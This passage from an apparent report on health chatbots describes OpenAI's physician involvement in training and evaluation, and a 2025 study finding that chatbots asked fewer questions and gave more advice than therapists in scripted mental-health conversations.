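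According to Fierce Healthcare, OpenAI executives said that hundreds of physicians help to "train and evaluate" its health features. That is more explicit about training than the January announcement was, but it is still unclear how much of the physicians' work is training and how much is evaluation. The executives also said that over 70% of early users had kept asking their health questions in the main chat. For those users, the training of ChatGPT's general models mattered more than anything specific to the Health space.

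### Chatbots compared with therapists

Triage tests score a decision, but a therapist also has to keep a conversation going. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025), 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots replied to the same scripted messages in two scenarios, one about a relationship and the other about depression, social anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Two raters counted the techniques in each set of replies. The paper lists affiliations with universities and the National Center for PTSD, but none with a chatbot company.

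| Average per participant or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total words | 392.5 | 1,414.9 |

The therapists asked roughly twice as many questions as the chatbots, which gave more than twice as much advice and used over three times as many words. Scholich concludes that general-purpose chatbots were unsuitable for mental health conversations, particularly in a crisis. This conclusion applies to chatbots from May 2024, before the GPT-4o episode and the October 2025 update.

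The result looks very different from that of the blind comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which users and therapists found the models' replies clearer and more supportive than therapists' posts. The tasks explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used single questions from a public website, where a full, reassuring answer is welcome and the person asking may never return. In a conversation, the same answer can keep the person from saying what they were about to say.

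Ordinary preference data could encourage chatbots to give advice rather than ask questions. An annotator who compares two replies to one message sees the advice, but not how the user would have answered a good question. Scholich's scripts had the same limitation, since the next message was fixed whatever the therapist or chatbot had asked. To reward useful questions, a developer would need annotators to judge whole conversations in which the user's answers depend on what the model asks.
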